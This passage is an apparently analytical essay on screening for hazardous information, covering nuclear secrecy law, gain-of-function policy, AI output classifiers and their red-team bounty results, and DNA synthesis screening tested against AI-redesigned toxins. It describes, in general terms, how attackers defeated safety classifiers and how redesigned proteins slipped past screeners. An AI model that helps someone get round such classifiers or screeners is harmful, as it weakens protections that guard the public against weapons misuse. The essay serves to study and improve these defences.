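A court had to apply the rule in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish an article by the journalist Howard Morland on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had no security clearance and had pieced it together from published material, interviews and tours of weapons plants. The magazine sent a draft to the Department of Energy to check its accuracy. Officials replied that the draft contained Restricted Data, and the government sued to stop publication.

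Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction. He accepted that the article was not a do-it-yourself guide to a hydrogen bomb, but thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner. He had to estimate for himself how much the article would help a particular kind of reader, because the statute's list of subjects provided no such estimate.

The information was already getting out while the case was in court. A researcher found reports on weapon design, declassified by mistake, on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. In September a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed a letter from a computer programmer, Charles Hansen, that contained much of the same information. The government dropped the case the next day, so no appeals court ever ruled on whether information can constitutionally be born secret. *The Progressive* published the article in November. By suing, the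 government had also publicly revealed that Morland was roughly right, which is the kind of backfire Bostrom warns about.

### Secrecy orders on inventions

Under the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, patent office staff compare applications with a list of sensitive technologies and send the matches to defence agencies. A 1971 version of the list, which later became public, included solar cells more than 20% efficient. A program could easily apply that test, but it would now flag many ordinary rooftop panels.

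The agencies then decide which of these inventions are dangerous. If the head of an interested agency believes that publication would harm national security, the patents commissioner must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025). While the order is in force, the office neither publishes the application nor grants the patent.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity* cites patent office figures showing 6,471 secrecy orders in force at the end of fiscal 2024. The office imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and rescinded 40. The Navy and the Air Force together requested 281 of the new orders. The video *Your patent sucks* gives a later total of 6,543, which Breaking Silence Press attributes to Federation data running to fiscal 2025.

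We can't tell from these totals whether inventions became more dangerous or reviewers became more cautious. The Federation of American Scientists (2018) noted that the government had not released its criteria. Without them, outsiders cannot estimate how many of the orders are mistakes.

The system also rarely affects people outside government work. The patent office imposed 25 orders on private inventors in fiscal 2023 and none in 2024, while *Your patent sucks* puts the number for 2025 at 18. It applies only to inventions that somebody tries to patent, so reviewers never see a design that an inventor just posts online or that a language model gives to a user.

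### Lists of pathogens and experiments

American policy on dangerous biological research combines a list of agents with a list of experiments. In May 2024 the White House science office published a policy for federally funded work, to take effect a year later. Its first category covers research that meets all of these conditions:

- The work involves an agent or toxin on a specified list.
- Researchers can reasonably expect it to produce one of nine outcomes, such as making the agent spread more easily or resist treatment.
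- They can also reasonably expect that somebody could misapply the results to pose a significant threat.

A second category, with stricter review, covers work expected to make pathogens more capable of causing a pandemic.

A program can compare the name of a virus with a list. The second condition requires a prediction, which experts sometimes get wrong. In 2001, for example, Australian scientists trying to make mice infertile reported that they had accidentally produced a mousepox virus that killed even vaccinated animals. The third condition is close to the question a guard faces with any dual-use answer, and the policy leaves it to researchers, their institutions and funding agencies.

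The day before the policy was due to take effect, President Trump signed an executive order requiring the science office to revise or replace it within 120 days. The order also required agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" at least until the new policy was complete. It defines this as research on an infectious agent or toxin, where the research could have significant consequences for society and seeks or achieves one of seven outcomes.

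The new definition has no list of agents, so it can cover a pathogen that nobody thought to list, but it also drops the one condition that a program could have checked. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement policy, which left agencies to apply the order's definition case by case.

### Learning a category from examples

Reviewers who use these rules often recognise a dangerous case without being able to state a test for it. A classifier can mechanise some of that judgement without a stated test. People label examples, and training adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels.

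In 2022 Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, tested how reliable such a program could become. The test was a small version of Christiano's proposal to search for catastrophic behaviour and train against it, with injuries in fiction standing in for catastrophe. A language model continued snippets of fan fiction, and a classifier scored each continuation for injury. If the score was above a strict threshold, the system discarded the continuation and generated another.

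On ordinary snippets, this reduced the share of continuations with an injury from about 2.4% to 0.003%, close to the smallest rate the researchers could measure. The researchers then paid people to search for the classifier's mistakes and trained it on the ones they found. The average time a person needed to find a new mistake rose from 20 minutes to 44, or from 13 to 26 with software that suggested changes to the text. Redwood later said its first announcement of the results had been too positive.

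A classifier that failed about three times in 100,000 on ordinary text still failed within an hour when somebody tried to make it fail. Injury in a story is also easier to judge than the effects of a chemistry answer, because the text itself describes the injury.

### From written categories to a verdict

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) describe in *Constitutional Classifiers* how Anthropic applied the approach to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They begin with a "constitution", a list in ordinary English of what the system should block and allow. For chemical weapons, the blocked categories include acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals, while the allowed ones include explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household products. Without the allowed categories, the classifier would tend to block anything that sounded like chemistry.

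A language model that has not been trained to refuse harmful requests then writes questions in each category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples so that the classifiers don't depend on particular wording. The researchers add a large pool of harmless conversations, written by contractors rather than taken from users. They then train one classifier to judge questions and another to judge answers.

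The second classifier works while the model is still writing. After each token, which is a word or piece of a word, the classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If the estimate goes above a threshold, the system stops the answer.

If the threshold is 0.5 and the scores after successive tokens are 0.02, 0.05, 0.31 and 0.64, the system stops at the fourth token, but the user may already have seen the first three. The stop must also follow the verdict promptly. In one test, a programming error let users receive up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged an answer.

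A lower threshold catches more dangerous answers but also blocks more harmless ones. Sharma and colleagues used collections of test conversations to set limits on false alarms, then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those limits.

### What the first version achieved

Anthropic offered up to $15,000 to anyone who could get a prototype to answer ten forbidden questions. About 183 people took an active part, and Sharma and colleagues estimate that they spent over 3,000 hours on it. None of the 113 reports they submitted answered all ten questions with even half the detail of an unprotected model. The most successful participant got fully detailed answers to six.

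An attacker who needs every step of a long process may gain little from getting only some of them. If the chance of a detailed answer is 60% at each step, the chance of getting one for all ten steps is 0.6<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.6%. Sharma and colleagues use a similar model to argue that the classifiers could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude. They present it only as an illustration. The model assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard, but an attacker may already know most of them and need help with only one.

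The prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, so nobody could have sold it as a product. An improved version, which covered only chemical weapons, was much more usable:

| | Without classifiers | With classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks blocked, of types kept out of training | 14% | Over 95% |
| Additional refusals of real traffic | | 0.38 percentage points |
| Additional computing | | 23.7% |

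These results come from an automated test, whereas the 3,000 hours of human effort went into attacking the prototype. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations. Even with a better classifier, adding subjects to the list increases refusals. When the researchers applied the improved method to the full range of weapons, the system refused about 1.74% of traffic.

### A cheaper successor

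*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer system that differs from the first mainly in what the classifier reads and when the compute-heavy part runs.

The earlier system judged answers without seeing the questions. But "heat it gently for an hour" could come from a soup recipe or from instructions for making something dangerous. The new classifier reads the question and the answer together. This works better but takes more compute, so the system first uses a test that needs very little compute to select which exchanges the classifier will read.

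The cheap test is a linear probe. While a language model writes, it computes long lists of numbers called activations, which represent the text so far. The probe multiplies each activation by a fixed weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability of harm. If *x* is the list of activations, *w* the weights and *b* a constant, then

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot x + b)}}$$

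The probe adds almost no computation because it uses activations the model has to compute anyway. Cunningham and colleagues calculate that, for one of Google's open models, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

Training a probe to work mid-answer is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges. If two answers begin with the same harmless paragraph and only one goes on to something dangerous, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph. Cunningham and colleagues instead give most of the weight in training to the places where the probe is most confident of harm. The probe can then give the opening a low score with little penalty, as long as it scores the dangerous part high. They also average the scores over 16 tokens,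 so that one odd word does not stop an answer.

In the final system, the probe sends suspicious exchanges to a separate classifier, and the verdict depends on a weighted average of the two scores. The researchers ran the system on Anthropic's real traffic in December 2025 without letting it block anything. Out of every 100,000 requests, the probe sent about 5,500 to the classifier, and the system would have refused 50.

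| System | Computing cost (earlier system = 100) | Serious failures per million attacks | Real traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier system | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Question and answer read together | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two stages, without a probe | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Two stages, with a probe | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

A serious failure here is an attack that gets substantial answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. The final system uses about one fortieth as much computing as the second. Cunningham and colleagues compare their refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% in the 2025 paper, but their own version of the earlier system refused only 0.073%, so the improvement is smaller than that comparison suggests. Both intermediate systems refused less than the final one.

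The failure rates are also weaker evidence of improvement than they appear. Testers found one serious failure in about 198,000 attempts on the final system. At the earlier system's rate, we would expect 3.7, and the chance of seeing one or none would be about 12% if attempts were independent. Experts can still defeat classifiers of this kind, and some outside the bounty programme defeated the two-stage system that had no probe. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and none found a method that got substantial answers to all eight questions. That is better evidence of progress than the difference in rates.

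### OpenAI's biology monitors

OpenAI's system also has two stages, but the first sorts by subject. Cunningham and colleagues describe a small, fast classifier that determines whether a text relates to biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model compares the text with a written list of biological threats and identifies which part of the list, if any, it falls under. The system can then block the answer.

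Recognising biology is much easier than recognising dangerous biology, so the first stage can use little compute without missing much. But it sends every homework question about cells to the second stage. Anthropic's probe checks for signs of danger from the start, so it can let most of those questions through.

OpenAI introduced monitors like these as its models approached the level where it thought they might help a novice make a weapon. It decided to treat the main reasoning model in the GPT-5 release as "High capability" in biology and chemistry, according to the *GPT-5 System Card*. The best-known detection rate is for an earlier monitor, used on o3 and o4-mini. That monitor blocked 98.7% of risky requests in a test, according to the technology site Nerdschalk. OpenAI acknowledged that the test left out people who rephrase a request after being refused. The figure may also not apply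 to the two-stage system.

OpenAI explains in *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* that human reviewers work alongside its automated monitors, and that it may suspend accounts and, in the worst cases, tell the police. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) adds that the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests if a user looks potentially high-risk. This could also penalise honest virologists for asking questions that are normal in their field.

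A monitor has more chances to catch someone who makes repeated requests. *Risky Business*, from the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, reports OpenAI's finding that making a weapon would probably take weeks or months of questions. If a monitor caught only half of the dangerous requests, and its misses were independent, an attacker would get 20 in a row past it about once in a million tries. Real misses are unlikely to be independent, because whatever fooled the monitor once may fool it again. Still, a provider that reviews an account's whole history needs to catch only one of the 20 requests to start an investigation.

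### When almost every flag is false

Dangerous requests are rare, and this makes even an accurate classifier's alarms hard to interpret. Suppose a model produces 100 million outputs, of which 100 are hazardous. A classifier catches 99% of the hazardous ones and wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest. (The numbers are invented, although 0.05% is also the share of traffic that Anthropic's newer system flagged.)

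| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hazardous outputs | 99 | 1 |
| 99,999,900 harmless outputs | About 50,000 | About 99,949,900 |

Only 99 of about 50,100 flags are correct, or one in 506. In general, if a share *h* of outputs is hazardous, and the classifier catches a share *c* of those and wrongly flags a share *f* of the others, the share of flags that are correct is

$$\frac{hc}{hc + (1-h)f}$$

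Catching the last hazardous output would hardly change this fraction. Cutting the false flags by a factor of ten would make one flag in 52 correct. For half the flags to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless output in a million.

A flag that is wrong 505 times out of 506 may still justify withholding an answer if the rare correct one prevents a disaster, but it would be a very poor reason to call the police. Human reviewers can check the flags before anyone takes more serious action, but at five minutes each, 50,100 flags would take about 4,200 hours. A service with a billion outputs a day would have ten times as many flags every day, enough work for about 5,200 full-time reviewers.

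A second classifier can remove many of the false flags. If it kept 99% of the correct flags and only 1% of the false ones, about 600 flags would remain, 98 of them correct. But this works only if the two classifiers make different mistakes. Both may wrongly flag a student's question about toxins for the same reason. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe and their separate classifier agreed less closely on attacks than two separate classifiers did, which helps explain why the probe improved the combination.

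The average also hides how false flags are distributed across subjects. If 1% of the outputs in the example concerned biology and all the false flags fell on them, the rate for biology would be 5%, not 0.05%. Sharma and colleagues found that false alarms increased more for questions about chemistry than for general traffic. Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen* reports that its writer set off Claude Fable 5's safety filter in June 2026 by asking "What is protein?"

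The writer still got an answer despite that mistake. According to *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, Fable passes flagged requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (the use of one model's answers to train another) to a weaker model, and tells the user it has done so. This is sensible when few flags are correct. The weaker model can explain protein well, and presumably offers less help with a weapon. But a scientist who needs the stronger model for difficult, legitimate work still loses its help.

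### A release that waits for better filters

*Redeploying Fable 5* reports that Anthropic's new cybersecurity classifier flagged harmless requests more often during routine programming. Choosing a threshold for flagging requests is harder with a stronger model, because a harmful request that gets through can do more damage and a false alarm deprives the user of more help.

In November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company would not generally release new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse, including filters, improved. Press accounts differ on the scope of the pause. Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks* reports that it covers some of the company's frontier models, while Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to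 improve safety* describes a general pause on new advanced models. Tech Trenches' sceptical commentary *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that Anthropic had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on November 9, three weeks before the announcement.

At the same time, Anthropic announced a delay in training its next model. Tech Trenches complains that the delay will last until Anthropic is satisfied, and that nobody outside can check. A pause that depends on filters could avoid this criticism, because filters have measurable error rates. Anthropic could publish the detection rate it requires against determined attackers and the false alarm rate it will accept, and let an outside body test whether the filters meet both.

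### Hazards without a category

In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons. They published the result a few weeks later, and physicists soon understood that the uranium nucleus had split. A list of dangerous subjects from 1938 might have included explosives and poison gas, but nobody would have thought to include traces of barium. Congress defined Restricted Data in 1946, a year after atomic bombs destroyed two cities.

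A classifier has the same weakness, since its training examples come from categories that people have already defined. It may recognise a new nerve agent that resembles the old ones. But if a finding makes an unfamiliar kind of attack possible, nothing in the training examples would lead the classifier to score it highly, and we can't use its excellent results on known hazards to predict how it will do on such findings.

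Categories written in plain English are quick to change. Sharma and colleagues can add one to the constitution, generate examples and retrain, which should take much less time than passing an act of Congress. The hard part is noticing the hazard, and by the time someone does, the model may already have given the answer to its first readers.

Classifiers also sort texts by subject and by what they seem to offer, not by whether they are true. Any list of forbidden subjects that covered false reports that a drug is safe would also cover most of medicine.

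A provider could define a much broader category, such as "anything that could help cause a disaster", and have a capable AI model judge each text against it. Human experts can assess unusual findings this way, as they do with new attacks on encryption, but there are too few of them to read everything a model writes. AI judges could read it all, and the check would be mechanical in the sense that no person decides the individual case. However, the verdict might depend on which judge the provider chose.

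Hashemi, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Malicious Repurposing of Open Science Artefacts by Using Large Language Models*, provide some evidence on how far such judges agree. They had three models score 153 research proposals, all of them deliberately harmful, for harmfulness, feasibility and technical soundness. The overall score was the average of the three, on a scale from 1 to 5. Each judge scored three sets of 51 proposals, and its average varied little from one set to another:

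| Judge | Average overall score for each set |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.39 to 4.48 |
| Grok-3 | 3.96 to 4.09 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 3.54 to 3.79 |

The gap is less than one point, and the judges' scores were closest on harmfulness, so Hashemi and colleagues seem to overstate it a little when they call this strong disagreement. But a small gap can matter a great deal when a guard turns scores into verdicts. If a guard blocked every proposal scoring 4 or more, it would have blocked all the proposals in two of the three sets using GPT-4.1's scores, but passed at least half of the same proposals using Gemini's.

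A provider could reduce this problem by setting a separate threshold for each judge. But to choose the thresholds, it would need to know how the judges score harmless research, and this experiment didn't include any. Judges that all rate obviously malicious proposals as harmful might still score an ordinary paper with one dangerous paragraph differently from one another.

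## Checking a design where it would be made

A guard that scores a text has to predict what readers will do with it. If the text is a design for a molecule, it can also be checked later, because the design has no effect until somebody builds it. People who want to build a protein or a virus usually start by ordering DNA, and the supplier can check the order before making anything.

DNA is a chain of chemical units called nucleotides, which come in four kinds. A cell reads a gene three nucleotides at a time, and each triplet specifies one amino acid in a chain that folds into a protein. Researchers once had to copy genes from living organisms, but now they can type a sequence into a supplier's website and receive the DNA by post. Synthesis screening is the supplier's check on these orders and on orders for RNA, a close chemical relative of DNA.

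### How a supplier screens an order

In 2006 the *Guardian* newspaper bought a fragment of smallpox DNA from a company that had not properly vetted the purchase. Mehta and Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, count this among the episodes that pushed the industry to act. Large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium and agreed on a common procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

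1. The customer submits a sequence, along with details of who they are and where they work.
2. A program compares it with a database of "sequences of concern", which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins.
3. If the similarity passes a threshold, the program flags the order.
4. A specialist examines the match and investigates the customer, the institution and the intended use.
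5. The supplier makes and ships the DNA, or refuses.

The program compares proteins as well as nucleotides, according to *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026). There are 64 possible nucleotide triplets but only 20 standard amino acids, so quite different stretches of DNA can encode the same protein. Comparing nucleotides alone would miss some of these stretches.

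The simplest measure of similarity is percentage identity. Two proteins of 200 amino acids that match at 170 positions are 85% identical. Flagging every order above a fixed percentage causes many false alarms, because dangerous organisms share most of their genes with harmless relatives. Many suppliers therefore use a "best match" rule, which flags an order only if its closest match in a large general database is a sequence of concern. A gene that is 95% identical to one from the anthrax bacterium passes if it is 98% identical to one from a harmless soil bacterium.

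*Beyond sequence similarity* (2026) describes screening as an attempt to rule out danger with high confidence. It argues that in practice screening rules out only known hazards and their close variants, and still flags some harmless genes from regulated organisms.

Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told KPBS (2019) that the price of making genes was falling while the cost of screening stayed fairly constant, because each near match takes up the time of a highly paid employee. A program compares the sequences, but a specialist decides what to do with a flagged order. Specialists see only the orders that the program flags, so they can't catch a dangerous sequence that it misses.

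### Why similarity stands in for function

The supplier wants to know what a protein would do, but the program measures how closely the protein resembles those on a list. The comparison usually works because proteins that evolved from a common ancestor tend to have similar sequences, fold into similar shapes and do similar jobs.

Similarity can also mislead in both directions. CRM197, an ingredient of several vaccines, is essentially harmless, although it differs from diphtheria toxin at only one of 535 amino acids. A specialist who recognises the protein and sees that the customer makes vaccines can clear the order.

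A protein that keeps a toxin's function but no longer resembles it in sequence is much worse, because nobody examines the order. Many different chains of amino acids can fold into nearly the same shape, and AI design tools are good at proposing new ones. Drug developers want this ability, for instance to make an enzyme more stable. Microsoft's researchers compare this kind of redesign to paraphrasing a sentence.

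### Testing the screeners against AI designs

In 2023 Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft were preparing for a workshop on AI safety in protein design. With the Nobel laureate David Baker, they used AI to redesign the toxin ricin and sent the sequences to four DNA companies. Nearly all the sequences passed screening, according to The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper.

Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues expanded this trial into a large study, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (*Science*, 2025). They used freely available design programs to generate more than 70,000 variants of 72 proteins of concern, including toxins and viral proteins. Another program predicted the shape of each variant. The researchers counted a variant as more likely to work if its predicted shape stayed close to the original's and the prediction's confidence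 score was nearly as high.

They then ran the variants through four screening tools. Two caught most of the variants, one had mixed results and one let most through, so thousands of variants passed at least one tool. The developers patched the tools, which then caught, on average, about 97% of the variants most likely to work.

About 3% of those variants still got through. An attacker who ordered 20 of them, each with a 3% chance of passing, would have a 46% chance of getting at least one. But they would also set off about 19 alarms on average, and the supplier would have their name and address. This is an advantage over a guard on a chatbot, which an attacker can often test from a series of anonymous accounts.

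The 97% figure may not apply to designs from later tools, because the developers knew what kind of variant to expect when they wrote the patches. The researchers also made none of the proteins. As the Hindustan Times points out in *Biosecurity needs upkeep* (2026), they did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and a similar predicted shape is only a clue. A protein can fold correctly and still do nothing because one important amino acid is in the wrong place.

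A later laboratory study used harmless proteins as substitutes. Its results suggest that the design tools may not be able to change a protein enough for a patched screener to miss it and still keep the protein working. That is reassuring about the tools tested, but such tools are improving quickly.

### Who may see the data

The study was an information hazard because a list of variants that pass screening would help an attacker. At the 2023 workshop, Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the US National Security Council, advised the researchers not to distribute their first report. They spent the next two years working with screening companies, which had fixes in place before the paper appeared.

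The published paper explains the weakness in general terms. The International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an organisation in Geneva, controls access to the sensitive data and sorts it into tiers by hazard. Researchers who want access must say who they are and what they intend to do, and experts review the request.

This method checks information at the point of delivery and relies on human judgement about each reader. It seems to suit a single dataset that a few dozen specialists may want. An AI company could not review a billion answers a day this way, though it could use something similar for a small class of especially dangerous outputs.

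### Shorter pieces

Suppliers also sell pieces of DNA much shorter than a gene, which laboratories can join together. In *The limits of sequence-based biosecurity screening tools*, Wittmann, Wheeler and colleagues (2026) tested whether the four patched tools could recognise such pieces. They cut the DNA for 5,505 proteins of concern, nearly all of them AI redesigns, into about 700,000 fragments between 25 and 200 nucleotides long. They did the same with 1,036 harmless proteins, which gave about 170,000 fragments. They counted a tool as catching a protein if it flagged any of that protein's fragments.

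They scored each tool with Matthews correlation coefficient, which combines both kinds of error. Let *tp* be the number of hazardous proteins the tool flags, *fn* the number it misses, *tn* the number of harmless proteins it passes and *fp* the number it wrongly flags. Then

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{tp \times tn - fp \times fn}{\sqrt{(tp+fp)(tp+fn)(tn+fp)(tn+fn)}}$$

A perfect tool scores 1, and random guessing scores about 0. Suppose we test a tool on 100 hazardous and 100 harmless proteins. If it classifies 90 of each correctly, it scores (8,100 − 100)/10,000 = 0.8. If it classifies 75 of each correctly, it scores 0.5.

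Two of the four tools screened fragments as short as about 50 nucleotides nearly as well as whole genes. The third missed many hazardous fragments, and the fourth flagged too many harmless ones, although newer versions of both did better. At 50 nucleotides the tools' scores ranged from about 0.5 to 0.8, so the quality of a supplier's screening depends heavily on its choice of software.

Live orders would probably be harder to screen. The test included an AI redesign only if at least three of the four tools had flagged it as a whole gene, which left out the designs that were hardest to recognise. About 84% of the test proteins were hazardous, whereas nearly all real orders are harmless, so a modest rate of false alarms would create far more work than one would expect from the test. Each tool also received all the fragments of a protein as a single order, and a supplier who saw only some of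 them would have fewer chances to notice the hazard.

### Predicting what a protein does

A screener that could predict function directly would not need to rely on resemblance. US policy briefly moved in this direction. From October 13, 2026, a federal standard was due to require suppliers to catch sequences that are dangerous because of what they do, even if they resemble nothing on a government list. Eleven days before the deadline, Ram (2026) noted in *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* that the government had not issued its promised guidance on how to do this. In November a new policy replaced the standard and made the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) responsible for maintaining the list of sequences of concern and the algorithm for identifying them.

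Suppliers could hardly have complied in October anyway. Wittmann and colleagues reported in July 2026 that developers had begun work on screening by function, but nobody had a system ready for use. For a long sequence, a program can predict the shape of the encoded protein and compare it with those of known toxins. This does not work for short pieces. Fifty nucleotides encode at most 16 complete amino acids, too few to have a characteristic shape, and harmless proteins may contain the same stretch. Wittmann and colleagues think that judging short pieces reliably would probably require wider context, such as the customer's other orders.

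The start-up Radical Numerics says its model identifies both natural and AI-engineered pathogens without an internet connection, according to a Wired report listed in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Working offline would let companies screen confidential designs on their own computers. To judge the model as a screener, though, we would need to know how often it flags harmless sequences and how well it detects hazards unlike those in its training data.

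For now, screening for similarity to known sequences still catches a lot. Researchers at Stanford and the Arc Institute used AI to design the genomes of 16 working viruses that infect bacteria. *ADAPT* (2026) notes that these genomes are close enough to natural ones for existing screening to detect, but warns that current rules were not written with this trend in mind. *Synthetic nucleic acids in a post-agent biosecurity Era* (2026) raises the more basic problem that people could, in theory, build many harmful constructs that use no sequence from any pathogen. Even a perfect comparison against a list of pathogens would miss these.

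An accurate predictor of harm would also be dangerous to share. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues at Collaborations Pharmaceuticals described misusing their own drug-discovery model as an exercise for a security conference. The model normally proposed molecules and penalised those that a second program predicted to be toxic. The researchers made it reward predicted toxicity instead. In less than six hours it generated 40,000 molecules that scored above their chosen threshold, including the nerve agent VX, which was not in the training data. Many of the others were new, and the second program predicted that some would be more toxic than known chemical weapons.

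The researchers made none of the 40,000 molecules, so these are only predictions, and many may be harmless or impossible to make. But the toxicity program, originally a safety feature, became the most useful part of the system for finding poisons. A program that accurately recognised dangerous proteins could similarly help an attacker choose among candidate designs. Its developers would have good reason to restrict access, which is difficult if customers run copies offline.

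### What the law requires

Screening of synthetic DNA orders in the United States was voluntary for years, except as a condition of some government funding. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy with penalties. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) explains in *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026) that anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must screen every order of 50 nucleotides or more with software that NIST has verified, check its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years.

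NIST will also test the screening systems by attacking them itself, so the government no longer has to rely on suppliers' own claims. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one person's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. Drew Endy of Stanford welcomes the move from voluntary to verified screening but doubts that NIST will have the money to do so much work so quickly, as Wang Fang (王方, 2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, a Chinese summary of reporting by *Science*.

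The policy does not bind private companies or individuals who take no federal research money. Suppliers that serve customers both with and without federal funding may screen everybody, but nothing requires them to. Two bills in Congress, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, could extend the requirement to the whole market. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI called for such a law in June, in an open letter that FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) describes. Their companies already run guards on their own models' answers, but they evidently do not regard those guards as sufficient.

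The European Commission proposed a broader rule in December 2025 as part of its Biotech Act. It would require every business that makes or sells synthetic DNA or RNA in the European Union to screen, with penalties of up to 5% of annual global revenue. Mehta and Hopkins expect the Union to adopt it in 2027. It was still a proposal on October 7, 2026, when a committee of Austria's upper house debated it (OTS, *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats*, 2026).

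Britain has had screening guidance since October 2024 but no legal requirement. Ministers are considering a law, which might amend existing legislation to make suppliers check customers and report suspicious orders, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). China has no national screening policy, although large Chinese suppliers such as BGI belong to the industry consortium and say they follow its procedure.

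A large country's rules can also affect orders from abroad, because suppliers want access to its market. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that American buyers account for 30% to 40% of synthetic DNA purchases, and that American requirements could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders. That would require a rule for the whole American market, but the November policy covers only part of it.

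### Can screening replace a check on the text?

If nobody could build a dangerous design without passing a screener, AI companies could let their models discuss protein design freely and rely on suppliers to stop dangerous orders. The proof that an exact monitor exists for listed actions shows that this argument assumes every user must take some step, such as a purchase, where someone is watching with a list of what to stop and the power to stop it.

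Synthesis screening comes fairly close to this, which is why biosecurity researchers value it so highly. But it is only a reliable checkpoint if buyers can't avoid it. In *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, Jason Gammack, who heads a DNA supplier, complains that companies that skip screening may win the orders that careful ones turn away.

The biosecurity nonprofit Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of companies to be screening by 2030, according to *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian, 2026). Suppose eight of ten suppliers screen, and each catches 90% of dangerous orders. An attacker who picks a supplier at random then has a 28% chance of getting the order through. This combines a 20% chance of choosing a supplier that does not screen with an 8% chance of choosing one that screens but misses the order. If the attacker knows which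 two suppliers do not screen, they can order from either one and get through every time.

Monrad and colleagues therefore also want to keep attackers uncertain about which suppliers would let an order through. This may be hard to combine with certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers are certified. Reporting failed attempts helps more reliably, because the police can then visit whoever placed the order.

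A supplier also sees only its own orders. According to Wang, Kevin Esvelt of MIT warns that screening with a 50-nucleotide minimum can still miss very short pieces and purchases spread across several companies. Monrad and colleagues say that screening only gene-length orders is no longer enough, because new methods can assemble genomes from short pieces. They add that what AI agents can now do may make many current screening procedures inadequate without further patches, and concede that screening may one day become less robust than they had hoped.

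If the same AI system can produce a dangerous design and help its user get the design past a supplier, a failure by the guard on the text makes a failure at the supplier more likely. We therefore could not calculate the chance of both failing by simply multiplying their failure rates. A good screener still lets the guard allow more ordinary protein design, because the supplier has a good chance of recognising a dangerous product. The guard can then be stricter with requests for help in avoiding the supplier's check.

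### Machines on the bench

A bench-top synthesiser prints DNA in the buyer's own laboratory, so no supplier checks the sequence. AIChE's *AI-Designed Proteins Expose Gaps in Biosecurity* (2025) quotes James Diggans of the DNA company Twist Bioscience on an earlier American approach, which encouraged manufacturers to screen buyers of the machines. Screening a buyer once cannot reveal what they print later.

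The November policy moves the check into the machine. A new synthesiser that a federally funded laboratory buys must run only jobs that a verified screener has authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This restores an outside observer, as long as the owner cannot disable the check. Preventing that is a harder engineering problem than screening at a supplier, because the owner has the machine to themselves.

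The rule does not cover machines already in use. Gronvall notes that the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back or exchange them but does not require it. Monrad and colleagues say that, as far as they can tell, nobody works full time on securing bench-top synthesisers.

Gronvall notes that people can also alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Laboratories also exchange live pathogens and ready-made genetic material. Sentinel Bio has started a programme on these materials and on contract laboratories that do experiments for paying customers. Each of these routes could have its own check, but each would need an observer and a list.

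### Small molecules

Chemistry has no equivalent of the DNA order. Synthetic DNA always consists of the same few units in a particular sequence, so the order form describes the product completely. There may be many ways to make a small molecule such as a drug or a nerve agent, each starting from different chemicals. Someone who makes it at home never has to tell anyone what the final product is.

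Governments therefore watch the ingredients. The Chemical Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1997, lists toxic chemicals and their precursors, the substances used to make them. Countries must declare certain quantities and accept inspections. But some precursors also go into inks, pesticides and plastics, so a purchase is rarely suspicious by itself. In 1995, before the treaty came into force, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo released sarin on the Tokyo subway, killing more than a dozen people. It had made the sarin with chemicals bought through companies it controlled.

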